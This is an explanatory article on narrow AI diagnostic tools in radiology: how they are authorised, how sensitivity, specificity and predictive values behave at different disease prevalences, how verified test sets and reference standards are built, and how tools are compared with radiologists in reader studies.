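# Narrow diagnostic AI with verified databases and human review in radiology: evidence and trade-offs

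## Narrow diagnostic tools, verified databases and human review: the basic terms

A narrow diagnostic tool is software that answers one or a few fixed questions about one kind of medical image, such as whether a chest CT scan shows a blood clot in the lungs or whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer. Hospitals use such tools in radiology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound. Developers and hospitals test them against a verified database, a collection of cases in which a tissue sample, follow-up or an expert panel has confirmed each diagnosis. A physician usually reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Whether this combination is safe and useful depends on how often the tool errs, in which patients, and whether the reviewer notices the errors.

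### What a radiologist does and what the tool adds

A radiologist's work starts with another physician's question. Suppose an emergency doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and orders a CT scan with a contrast dye that makes blood vessels appear bright white. The radiologist checks hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps in the bright vessels, compares the scan with any earlier ones, and writes and signs a report. In it, the radiologist answers the question about the clot and describes any other findings, such as a tumour or a broken rib. Radiologists make mistakes, and the Colombian newspaper El Espectador cites estimates of an average error rate of 3% to 5% in diagnostic imaging, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

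A narrow tool deals with one part of that reading. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a clot-detection tool that a large US academic health system installed at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The software checks each scan as it enters the radiologists' queue. If it flags a suspected clot, the scan moves to the top of the queue with a bright orange alert and a preview of the key slice, with a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator. The grey indicator means only that the tool did not flag a clot, so a scan with a lung tumour and no clot gets the same indicator as a healthy scan.

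This narrowness makes the tool testable. It takes one type of image and returns a yes or no, so anyone with enough confirmed cases can count its errors. Generative AI is much harder to test. According to *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), from the legal news site Mondaq, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, noted in an August 2026 discussion paper that generative devices might accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and produce outputs that vary.

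### Four uses

Some tools draw a box or an outline around a suspicious spot, and the radiologist decides what the spot is. The FDA calls this computer-aided detection (CADe).

Other tools, known as CADx, estimate how likely a spot is to be cancer or what type of lesion it is. A single product can both find spots and assess them. The company release *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) describes software that finds lung nodules between 4 and 30 mm across on chest CT, then characterises each one by its texture, calcification and whether its edge is spiky.

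Triage tools (CADt), such as the clot detector, move scans they flag as urgent up the queue. The radiologist still reads the scans, so the benefit is that urgent ones are read sooner. But moving a scan up delays others, and a patient whose clot the software missed waits behind the patients it flagged.

The fourth use is sorting examinations by risk, mostly in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. The tool scores each examination, and the programme uses the score to decide how much human reading it gets. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently (double reading). A programme could keep two readers for high scores and assign one to low scores. If the tool misses a cancer, the error is more dangerous here than with a tool that only marks findings, because the low score also means one fewer reader who might have seen the cancer.

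Sorting mammograms by risk to decide who reads them is different from predicting a woman's future risk from a mammogram, although both produce a "risk score". RTTNews' *FDA Clears AI Tool That Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Before Diagnosis* (2026) reports on Mammo Risk, software that estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within the next three, four or five years. That estimate can guide how often she is screened, but it doesn't determine who reads her current images.

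### From image to flag

Most current tools contain a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network takes in an image as a grid of brightness values and outputs a score, say between 0 and 1. During training, developers run the network on images with known answers, measure how far each score is from the correct answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. They repeat this many thousands of times. The clot detector that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed is a convolutional network, a type that slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns. Its developer trained it on more than 15,000 scans annotated by experts.

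To turn the score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold, and the software flags every image that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms, even though the network itself doesn't change. Any figure for how many cancers a tool finds therefore applies only at a particular threshold.

### The two jobs of a verified database

A verified database can be used to test a diagnostic tool. Testers run the tool on cases it has never processed, because a network can do well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones. They compare each output with the reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. The Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology have been working towards shared test sets and performance registries for this purpose, according to *Medical Imaging*, Flanders's presentation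 to a National Academies workshop.

Radiologists can also consult the same kind of collection while reading images. In similar-case search, for example, a radiologist who sees an odd-looking nodule searches for past images that resemble it and looks up what those nodules turned out to be. Radiologists can also consult a verified database of texts, such as reference articles that experts have checked.

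A database that works well for testing a diagnostic tool may not work well for consultation. For testing, the mix of cases has to be close to what the hospital sees, including routine normal scans, or the measured error rates will not apply there. For consultation, a database is more useful when it has many rare and confusing cases, and it matters little if the mix is unrepresentative.

### How many tools there are

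The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. Its latest update, on 4 September 2026, covers decisions up to 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the September list. Of these, 1,230 (76%) are for radiology and 154 are for cardiovascular medicine, the second-largest category. Mesko also reports that none of the 1,614 uses generative AI.

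These figures are a rough guide to the number of narrow diagnostic tools. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the list is not comprehensive, since staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in published summaries and device classifications. The radiology entries also include whole MRI scanners and ultrasound machines, which use AI but don't diagnose anything. Counts for past years also change because the FDA sometimes adds older devices. The trade publication MedTech Dive, using the March 2026 version, gave 331 authorisations for 2025, while Mesko found 335 in the September version.

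Pouyan Golshani, an interventional radiologist, led a peer-reviewed count of the FDA list. In *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a release from his own company, GigHz, he suggests that radiology has so many of the devices because it already had digital images, common file standards and systems that carry scans to the person who reads them. His study did not test that explanation. It found that 502 of the 740 companies on the list had a single device.

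A hospital has to make many purchases when so many products each serve a single purpose. Flanders lists the drawbacks of narrow tools as a large annual running cost, few ways to bill for their use, and poor integration with the workstation where radiologists read. Some developers are responding by making tools that cover more findings. a2z Radiology AI (2026) reports three FDA-cleared devices that together cover 26 triage findings on CT of the abdomen and pelvis, with separate definitions and performance tests for the findings. Such a product is still narrow in the relevant sense, because each finding is a fixed question with its own error rate, but the hospital now has 26 error rates to check.

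Authorisation doesn't show that a device improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025, in all specialties. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that looked at outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Buyers can usually get only accuracy figures, so it helps to know exactly what those figures mean.

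### Measuring accuracy

A yes-or-no tool can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flag on a patient without the disease, and a false negative is a missing flag on a patient who has it. Four measures follow:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool correctly flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right.
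- Negative predictive value is the share of "normal" results that are right.

Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the proportion of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. The predictive values are the proportion of flagged patients who have the condition and the proportion of unflagged patients who do not. A radiologist looking at a flag knows the tool's output but not the patient's true condition, so the positive predictive value is the relevant measure.

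A single sensitivity figure is an average over easy and hard cases. Flanders reports that a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull had 82.2% sensitivity and 97.6% specificity in real use. The tool caught 95.0% of bleeds larger than 10 mm and 74.8% of smaller ones. It caught only 45.5% of subacute bleeds, which are no longer fresh. A hospital with many such patients would see lower sensitivity than the overall figure suggests.

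AUC, the area under the curve, lets testers compare tools without choosing a threshold. They move the threshold across its range, plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity), and measure the area under the resulting curve. AUC is also the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing two networks, but it averages over thresholds no hospital would choose, while an installed tool runs at a single threshold.

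If 10,000 people come for cancer screening and 80 of them have cancer, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 72 of the cancers and misses 8. It also flags 5% of the 9,920 people without cancer, which is 496 people. Of the 568 people flagged, 72 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 13%. Of the 9,432 people who get a "normal" result, 9,424 don't have cancer, so the negative predictive value is above 99.9%.

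So a tool that is right about 95% of healthy people and 90% of sick ones is wrong in seven flags out of eight. Nothing has malfunctioned. The healthy outnumber the sick by 124 to 1, and a small error rate among them swamps the true findings. If the same tool, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, moves to groups where the disease is more common, the flags become far more trustworthy:

| People with the disease, per 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Missed cases | Share of "normal" results that are right |
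|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 496 | 13% | 8 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 | 99.4% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 200 | 97.4% |

Predictive values from an emergency department therefore do not apply to a screening programme. Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is an even worse guide. In the screening example, the tool is correct for 9,496 of 10,000 people, or 95%, but a program that called everyone healthy without opening any images would be correct for 99.2%.

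Moving the threshold doesn't remove the problem. If a lower setting raised sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 90%, the tool would find 4 more cancers and raise 496 more false alarms. That is 124 more healthy people recalled or re-examined for each extra cancer found. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on the disease and on what a false alarm leads to.

### What the numbers mean for the reviewer

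Human review is supposed to catch the remaining errors, and there is good reason to expect it can. In El Espectador, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who detect 90%. Although the radiologists detect fewer overall, they will find some of the 5% that the tool missed, because people and software fail on different images. How many they find depends on how often they and the tool miss the same nodules. If a radiologist caught nine in ten of the tool's misses, only 0.5% of all nodules would go undetected, but the real catch rate is probably lower because nodules that a good tool misses are probably harder than average for people too.

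A false flag also gives the reviewer a location to check, whereas a missed cancer looks like any other "normal" result, with nothing marked to inspect. In the screening example, the reviewer sees false flags constantly but misses are rare. A reviewer who agreed with every "normal" would be right 9,424 times out of 9,432. At 50 such results a day, that reviewer would pass over one cancer roughly every five weeks, usually without learning of it at the time. Doctors would later find some of the eight as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due.

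High agreement with a tool's negative results is weak evidence of how carefully radiologists read the scans. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones, across 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. This gap could reflect automation bias, the habit of giving the tool's output more weight than it deserves. It could also appear if every radiologist ignored the tool and read each scan afresh, because most patients have no clot.

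All eight missed cancers in the screening example are among the 9,432 "normal" results. If physicians read only the flagged examinations, they would read 568 instead of 10,000, but they would find none of the eight cancers.

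## Building a test set with verified diagnoses

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC compare a tool's output with the reference standard. If the standard is wrong about a patient, a correct output counts as an error, and a wrong one can count as correct. Anyone who builds a test set has to decide which patients it should represent, how to confirm each diagnosis without help from the tool, and how to keep the cases away from the tool's developer until the test.

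### Choosing the patients

The builder starts by writing down the tool's intended use: which patients, which type of image, which question, and what happens after the tool flags an image. A tool for sorting outpatient chest X-rays needs different test cases from one for detecting collapsed lungs in intensive care, where many patients already have tubes in the chest.

The fairest sample is usually every examination over a given period. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used consecutive mammograms from a whole population and excluded few. It lists this as a main strength, because many earlier studies lacked a representative sample.

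Most diseases are rare, so a test set of consecutive patients contains few diseased cases. If 80 in 10,000 women have cancer, 1,000 consecutive mammograms contain about 8 cancers. A tool that finds 7 of them has a measured sensitivity of 88%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. *The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 preprint by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, gives the number of cases needed. If a tool's true sensitivity is 95%, testers need 68 diseased cases for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 85%, and 203 to show that it exceeds 90%. In the screening example, they would need about 8,500 consecutive mammograms to get 68 cancers and about 25,000 to get 203.

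Many testers therefore use an enriched set, which has a higher proportion of patients with disease than practice does. They collect known cancers and add a limited number of healthy patients. Sensitivity and specificity still apply to practice, provided that the cancers and the healthy patients are each as varied as those the hospital sees. Predictive values don't carry over. In the screening example, 13% of the tool's flags were right, but 95% would be right in a set where half the patients have cancer.

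Enrichment also skews accuracy estimates when the sick and healthy patients come from different sources. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) ran three AI systems on mammograms taken on GE and Philips machines in three Swedish regions. The systems' AUC rose when the cancers came from Philips machines and the healthy women from GE machines, and fell with the reverse combination. Combining cancers from early years with healthy women from later years also raised the AUC, mainly because the hospitals had changed machine models and software in between. The systems had not become better or worse at finding cancer. A builder can avoid the problem by drawing both groups from the same machines, clinics and years.

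### Four ways to verify a diagnosis

Testers can confirm a diagnosis using tissue samples, the patient's later outcome, a panel of experts, or the radiologist's original report.

| Method | Cost | Whom it leaves out or misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue sample | An invasive procedure, which doctors perform only when they suspect something | Patients whose disease nobody suspected |
| Follow-up | Years of waiting, and access to later records | Patients who leave the area; disease that began after the image |
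| Expert panel | Several specialists' time for every case | Disease that the image doesn't show; borderline cases |
| Existing reports | Little, since staff or software search text that already exists | Findings that the radiologist missed or left out |

A tissue sample usually gives the most certain diagnosis, but only for patients whom someone decided to biopsy. In screening, radiologists make most of those decisions, so a standard based on tissue favours them. Suppose ten women have cancer, and the radiologists recall seven of them, who then have biopsies. A tool flags six of those seven and two of the three they missed. The tool has found eight cancers and the radiologists seven, but if only cancers confirmed by biopsy count, the radiologists score seven out of seven and the tool scores six out of seven, with two false alarms.

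*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* lists verification bias among its limitations, because women whom the AI flagged but the radiologists did not recall had no further tests. The study also includes an analysis that counts cancers found at the next screening round or later, which partly corrects the bias.

Some test sets require stronger evidence to label a patient sick than to label one healthy. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, two radiologists had to agree on every case, and the researchers required tissue confirmation for cancers but not for benign cases. The radiologists could consult patients' records, including any biopsies from the following 12 months. If both radiologists missed a cancer and nobody biopsied it within that time, the patient would be labeled healthy,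 and a tool's correct detection would count as a false positive.

Follow-up can reveal such cancers, but the measured sensitivity depends heavily on how long testers wait. Schurz and colleagues scored the radiologists' original decisions against cancers diagnosed within one, two, three or four years of the mammogram. For the same decisions, sensitivity was 93% at 12 months, 73% at 24, 54% at 36 and 33% at 48. After one year, most of the known cancers are ones the radiologists caught, since a recall leads to a diagnosis within weeks. The cancers they missed are diagnosed later, which lowers the measured sensitivity.

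Some tumours that doctors found in the fourth year were probably too small to see on the original mammogram, or did not exist yet, so the 33% doesn't mean that radiologists overlooked two-thirds of visible cancers. Schurz and colleagues recommend three years as the shortest period that doesn't favour radiologists over AI. At three years, the three AI systems performed about as well as the radiologists, while at one year the radiologists were clearly ahead.

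Published studies often use shorter periods. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of AI in screening mammography, covers six studies that reported error rates. Two counted only cancers found at screening, and four also counted interval cancers found in the next 12 or 24 months. The error rates are therefore not directly comparable, and all six reference standards probably favour the radiologists.

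Confirming that someone is healthy can take even longer. For one group, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted a mammogram as cancer-free only after two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. This check is strict, but it excludes women who stopped attending screening.

Follow-up works less well for acute conditions such as a small clot in the lungs, which may dissolve without leaving a trace. Testers then usually rely on a panel of experts. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists independently read 229 CT examinations for 16 findings, without seeing the AI's output or the earlier readers' reports. They discussed their disagreements, and a third expert resolved any that remained. One experiment with chest X-rays used a larger panel of five experts.

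Experts often disagree, and a final label doesn't show how much. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that a majority vote hides that a case was borderline, and that anyone who publishes a labelled collection should also publish how much the readers agreed. His example is the classification of bone marrow cells, but the argument applies equally to a faint shadow on an X-ray. A common measure of agreement is kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A builder can also keep an "unclear" category and report the tool's score with and without those cases.

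Labels from existing reports cost the least but are the least reliable. Radiologists leave out findings that seem irrelevant to the clinical question, and they describe the same finding in different ways. Any mistake a radiologist made in the report carries over into the label. Once a hospital has installed a tool, radiologists write their reports after seeing its output, so those reports are no longer an independent check on it.

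### What the public chest X-ray collections got wrong

Report labels made the first very large public collections possible. The US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14 in 2017, and CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR followed in 2019. In all three, software extracted the labels from the text of reports. Many research groups trained and tested their networks on these images, so errors in the labels affected both the networks and their test results.

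One fault was the short list of categories. CheXpert has 14, so an uncommon finding is either put in a broad category or left unlabeled. Sanayei and colleagues trained one network on each of the three collections and tested them on an image from a patient whose heart was on the right side of the chest. All three networks classified the image as normal.

Signs of treatment in an image can also reveal the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many images labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A network can score well by recognising the tube, and then miss patients who have not been treated yet. To check for this, Sanayei and colleagues included 20 collapsed lungs with a tube and 20 without one.

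In *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, Kinahan, a radiology researcher at the University of Washington, uses the term "Frankenstein data sets" for collections assembled from unknown sources, with wrong labels and images duplicated across the training and test sets.

Developers still train on the old collections, but some newer projects pay experts to label the test images directly. The *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* was a competition to grade the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The organisers assigned one reader to each of the 2,079 training images and three readers to each image held back for validation and testing. Labelling errors do the most harm in the held-back images, since a network can learn from somewhat noisy labels but a wrong test label directly affects the score.

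### How a few wrong labels change the score

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The experts who set the standard recognise all 50, but they also label 19 of the 950 healthy patients (2%) as diseased. A perfect tool flags only the 50, so its sensitivity measured against the experts' 69 diagnoses is 50/69, or 72%. A worse tool that flagged the 50 and made the same 19 mistakes as the experts would score 100%.

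The effect is this large because the disease is rare. In an enriched set with 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients, the same 2% error would add only 10 wrong labels, and the perfect tool would score 500/510, or 98%.

Diagnoses that the experts miss affect different measures. If the experts had instead overlooked 10 of the 50 diseased patients, the perfect tool would still have a measured sensitivity of 100%, because it flags all 40 patients they labelled as diseased. Its measured specificity would fall only to 99%, but its measured positive predictive value would fall to 80%, because 10 of its 50 flags would count as false alarms.

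Correcting the reference standard by having experts re-examine only the cases where the tool disagreed with it biases the results in the tool's favour. This review corrects labels that unfairly counted against the tool, but misses errors that the tool and the standard share. In the 229-scan CT study, experts re-examined cases with the AI's output in view, but only to explore the errors. The reference standard used for scoring came from the blinded readings.

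### Labels that depend on the tool

The most direct form of contamination is counting the tool's own answer as a vote on the correct diagnosis. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a published commentary, criticises a study of dog and cat X-rays for doing this. The study treated the majority opinion as correct and included the AI among the voters. In a close case, the AI's vote could decide whether its own answer counted as correct.

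A less obvious form of this problem arises when people edit labels that AI has drafted. Editing is much faster than outlining diseased tissue slice by slice, and *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* notes that experts finished the labels for a public set of COVID-19 lung scans this way. But editors tend to fix the obvious errors and accept the doubtful ones. Suppose a tool misses 10 of 50 diseased patients, and editors who start from its output catch 6 of the misses. The edited labels then include only 46 diseased patients, of whom the tool found 40, so its measured sensitivity is 87% when its true sensitivity is 80%.

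A standard can also favour a tool trained on labels from the same source, even if nobody who set the standard saw AI output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much this matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, 28 days apart, once with a neural network's help and once without. About half the students had the help first. In the assisted session, each student answered, saw the network's answer with a heat map, and then gave a final answer. The network had learned from a public repository's labels, and the researchers chose the images so that it was right on 35 of the 50 by those labels.

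The students were 60.4% correct without help and 65.3% correct with it when scored against the repository's labels, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002). One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing the repository's labels, the network's output or the students' answers. They judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without help and 80.8% with it, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

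The students' answers before and after they saw the network's output help explain the difference. By the repository's labels, seeing the output raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the 23 unclear images and by 2.5 points on the 27 clear ones. So most of the apparent benefit came from students moving towards the repository's answer on images where the panel saw no definite answer. The repository's labels also hid some errors. The repository and the network both labelled two images "healthy" that the panel considered diseased. Students agreed with the network on these images 51 times, and the original scoring counted all 51 answers as correct.

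Dropping 23 images makes any effect harder to detect, so the researchers also ran the analysis on all 50. They treated the unclear images first as healthy and then as diseased, and found no significant benefit either way. Two secondary tests on the 27 clear images did find a small gain. However, the panel is not clearly more accurate than the repository. Its members agreed only slightly before they discussed the cases (kappa 0.18), and they gave higher grades on average than the repository did. The participants were teenagers with no medical training, working with a deliberately mediocre network, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much AI helps radiologists. It does show that the same answers can support or undermine a claim of benefit, depending on whose grades are used as the standard.

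The main safeguard is for experts to record their diagnosis before they see any AI output. This can work even when AI drafts the labels. In *Performance of an AI-powered visualization software platform for precision surgery*, AI outlined breast tumours on MRI and trained laypeople edited the outlines, but two radiologists measured the tumours on the raw images before they saw the labels. The separate expert reading uses up some of the time that AI drafting saves. A builder with a limited budget can use AI-drafted labels for training and reserve blinded experts for the test set.

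### Keeping the cases hidden

If developers repeatedly test and adjust a tool on the same test cases, its score can rise even when the tool is no better on new patients. Some organisations therefore sequester part of a collection, which means they run tools on it but never release the images.

The largest effort of this kind in the United States is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which three professional societies set up in August 2020 for research on COVID-19. Its open repository now holds more than 500,000 imaging studies, according to the RSNA, one of the three societies. MIDRC withholds about 20% of what it receives, and this hidden part contained more than 29,000 studies in September 2023.

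*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff make the split. They assign all of a patient's scans to the same side, because otherwise a network could be trained on one scan of a patient and tested on another. A program groups new patients by hospital, image type, COVID-19 status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity, then randomly assigns about a fifth of each group to the hidden side. In 2,000 trial splits of 5,000 patients, this matched the two sides more closely than a simple random draw did, except for very rare groups. The sample had only 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, so about three would go to the hidden side, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

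A developer who wants a test submits a finished tool and states its task and intended patients. MIDRC runs the tool on hidden cases in an isolated computing environment and reports the result to the developer, who can pass it on to the FDA. The sample has to suit the tool, because the patients in the collection as a whole don't resemble those of an ordinary hospital. Nearly half of the 5,000 patients in Baughan and colleagues' sample had tested positive for COVID-19. *Task-Based Sampling of Patient Data for Rigorous Machine Learning/AI Performance Assessment* describes a program that draws a sample to match the user's desired mix of patients, within the largest deviation the user allows in any subgroup.

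If the test set is secret, a developer or hospital that receives only a score can't look at the missed cases to find out what they had in common.

Buyers usually know even less about the tests that companies run themselves. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. The public summaries gave a sample size for 323 of them (median 300) and information on test sites for 127 (median four sites). Only 31 summaries, or 4.5%, described the patients' demographics. So for most devices, a hospital can't tell from the summary whether the company tested the tool on patients like its own.

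### Testing at the hospital that will use the tool

A hospital can run its own test, as Sanayei and colleagues did at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario that was considering a commercial tool to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. They collected 410 images: the 250 most recent and 160 chosen for being difficult or important. The second group included poor-quality images, urgent or unusual findings, and images with a single abnormality.

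The developer had reported 95.9% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, but on the 250 recent images the tool had 75.2% and 82.9%. Its sensitivity was between 50% and 52.5% on urgent, unusual and single findings. It also missed an obvious case of air trapped in the middle of the chest, which can require emergency surgery.

Some of this gap may come from the labels. The tool looks for ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs, the lining around them and the centre of the chest, while the hospital took its labels from reports, which can mention abnormalities elsewhere, such as in the bones. The tool would then be marked wrong for missing bone disease, which it isn't built to detect. But the lower figure may be the relevant one for a hospital that plans to put "normal" X-rays at the back of the queue, because a patient with an abnormality outside the ten still has to wait.

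The hard cases show where a tool fails, but they can't give its overall accuracy, because testers chose them for their difficulty. The groups are also small. With only 20 unusual findings, the tool could fall short of the developer's figure by anywhere from 23 to 69 percentage points. However, such a set takes little extra work to build. Sanayei and colleagues estimate that radiologists at their hospital, which takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year, could gather over 80% of the 410 images in six months by marking suitable cases as they worked. China's medical device regulator may also ask manufacturers for stress tests on rare or special cases, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, although it applies this requirement less strictly than others.

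Diagnostic networks often perform worse at new sites. Tushar, Dahal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility of the virtual imaging trials methodology for objective characterization*, trained several networks to diagnose COVID-19. On images from the same source as the training data, AUC was 0.77 to 0.85 for CT and 0.77 to 1.0 for chest X-rays. On outside data, even the networks trained on the most varied images reached only 0.73 to 0.76 for CT and 0.70 to 0.73 for X-rays. The perfect score on familiar X-rays should make a buyer suspicious, because COVID-19 is hard to diagnose from an X-ray alone and a network that never errs has probably learned something about where the images came from.

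Part of a loss in performance can come from the threshold, even when the network ranks patients well. In the Swedish study, all three systems separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE images. But when Schurz and colleagues set the threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, the false-positive rate rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. When they set it on Philips images and applied it to GE images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. A threshold set on women aged 40 to 49 more than doubled the false-positive rate when the researchers applied it to women of all ages.

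A hospital can correct this kind of error by choosing a new threshold, if the supplier allows it. It needs a representative local sample with verified diagnoses to do this, and it has to repeat the check when it buys new scanners. Some hospitals are preparing to do this routinely. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (2026) describes a large UK teaching hospital that has set up a server, separate from the systems doctors use for patients, where staff can run different suppliers' tools on de-identified local scans.

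## Comparing the tool with physicians

A hospital that has run a tool on its own verified cases knows how often the tool errs. It still needs to know how often its radiologists err on similar cases, and whether they err less with the tool's help. Researchers usually study these questions by running the tool alone on a large set of past examinations or by conducting a reader study, in which several physicians interpret the same past cases.

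### The tool alone

Testing a tool without physicians takes little of anyone's time, so the test can be very large. RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which researchers ran three commercial tools on 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 patients to see how early they could detect cancer. At 90% specificity, the tools flagged up to 19.7% of the cancer patients six years before their diagnosis, and up to 39.3% two years before.

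No group of radiologists could read that many mammograms for an experiment. But the result doesn't show what a radiologist would have done with the early flags. Some of the signs may have been too faint to justify a recall. A tool with 90% specificity also flags one in ten healthy women.

To include physicians in such a test, researchers usually rely on the decisions in the original reports. These decisions reflect real practice because radiologists made them in the clinic, with the patient's history at hand. However, the comparison favours the radiologists if the reference standard is based on biopsies.

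### Reader studies

If one group of radiologists read with the tool and another without it, a difference in performance could mean that one group had better radiologists. Many reader studies therefore use a crossover design, in which every radiologist reads every case twice, once with the tool and once without it. Half the radiologists start with the tool and the other half without it, so practice and fatigue affect both conditions about equally.

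The two readings are separated by a washout period, usually several weeks, so that readers have time to forget the cases. The Hungarian students who judged knee X-rays waited 28 days. If the washout is too short, a radiologist may remember a tumour that the tool marked in the first session and report it in the second, unaided session, which makes the tool look less useful than it is.

In a quicker version, each reader records an unaided answer, immediately sees the tool's output, and then revises the answer. This avoids the problem of readers remembering cases from an earlier session, but readers who know that help is coming may look less carefully at first, which makes the tool look more useful than it is.

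A study with 5 radiologists and 200 cases produces 1,000 readings, but these are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. The 5 radiologists are a small sample of all radiologists, just as the 200 cases are a sample of all patients. If R is the number of readers and C the number of cases, the uncertainty in the measured benefit is roughly:

variance = (variation between readers ÷ R) + (variation between cases ÷ C) + (remaining variation ÷ (R × C))

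Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, which reflects variation among radiologists. Suppose the tool's benefit varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 5 radiologists, the margin of error is at least ±3.5 points, even with unlimited cases. With 60, it can fall to about ±1 point. If an analysis ignores the first term, its results apply only to the radiologists who took part.

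A study comparing AI with radiologists does not need every radiologist to read every examination. In PI-CAI, an international comparison on prostate MRI, 62 radiologists produced 6,174 readings of 400 examinations (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*). Each radiologist read about 100 examinations, and a median of 18 radiologists read each one.

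Physicians also behave differently in an experiment. They know that the set probably contains far more disease than a normal day's work, so they may flag more. They look for one thing, are not interrupted by phone calls, and cannot harm a patient by making a mistake. But they often lack the patient's history and earlier scans. Some of these differences raise their accuracy and others lower it, so it is hard to correct for them. In *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) separates a tool's performance on a prepared dataset from its fit with the working day and its effect on patients, and argues that most studies assess only the first. His article is an opinion piece, but Lunde's count of outcome studies is consistent with this claim.

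### More cancers or fewer false alarms

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A tool has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the radiologists in a reader study average 80% and 93%.

| | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Correct for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 85 | 15 | 90 | 89.5% |
| Radiologists | 80 | 20 | 63 | 91.7% |

The tool finds 5 more patients than the radiologists but raises 27 more false alarms, or 5.4 for each extra patient. A company could truthfully advertise the tool's higher sensitivity even though the radiologists were right more often. The tool is better if a missed case does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a false alarm; otherwise, the radiologists are.

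Whether the tool is worth using also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If only 10 in 1,000 are ill, the same error rates produce about 59 extra false alarms for each extra patient found, so a tool that is worth using in a specialist clinic can be a poor choice for screening.

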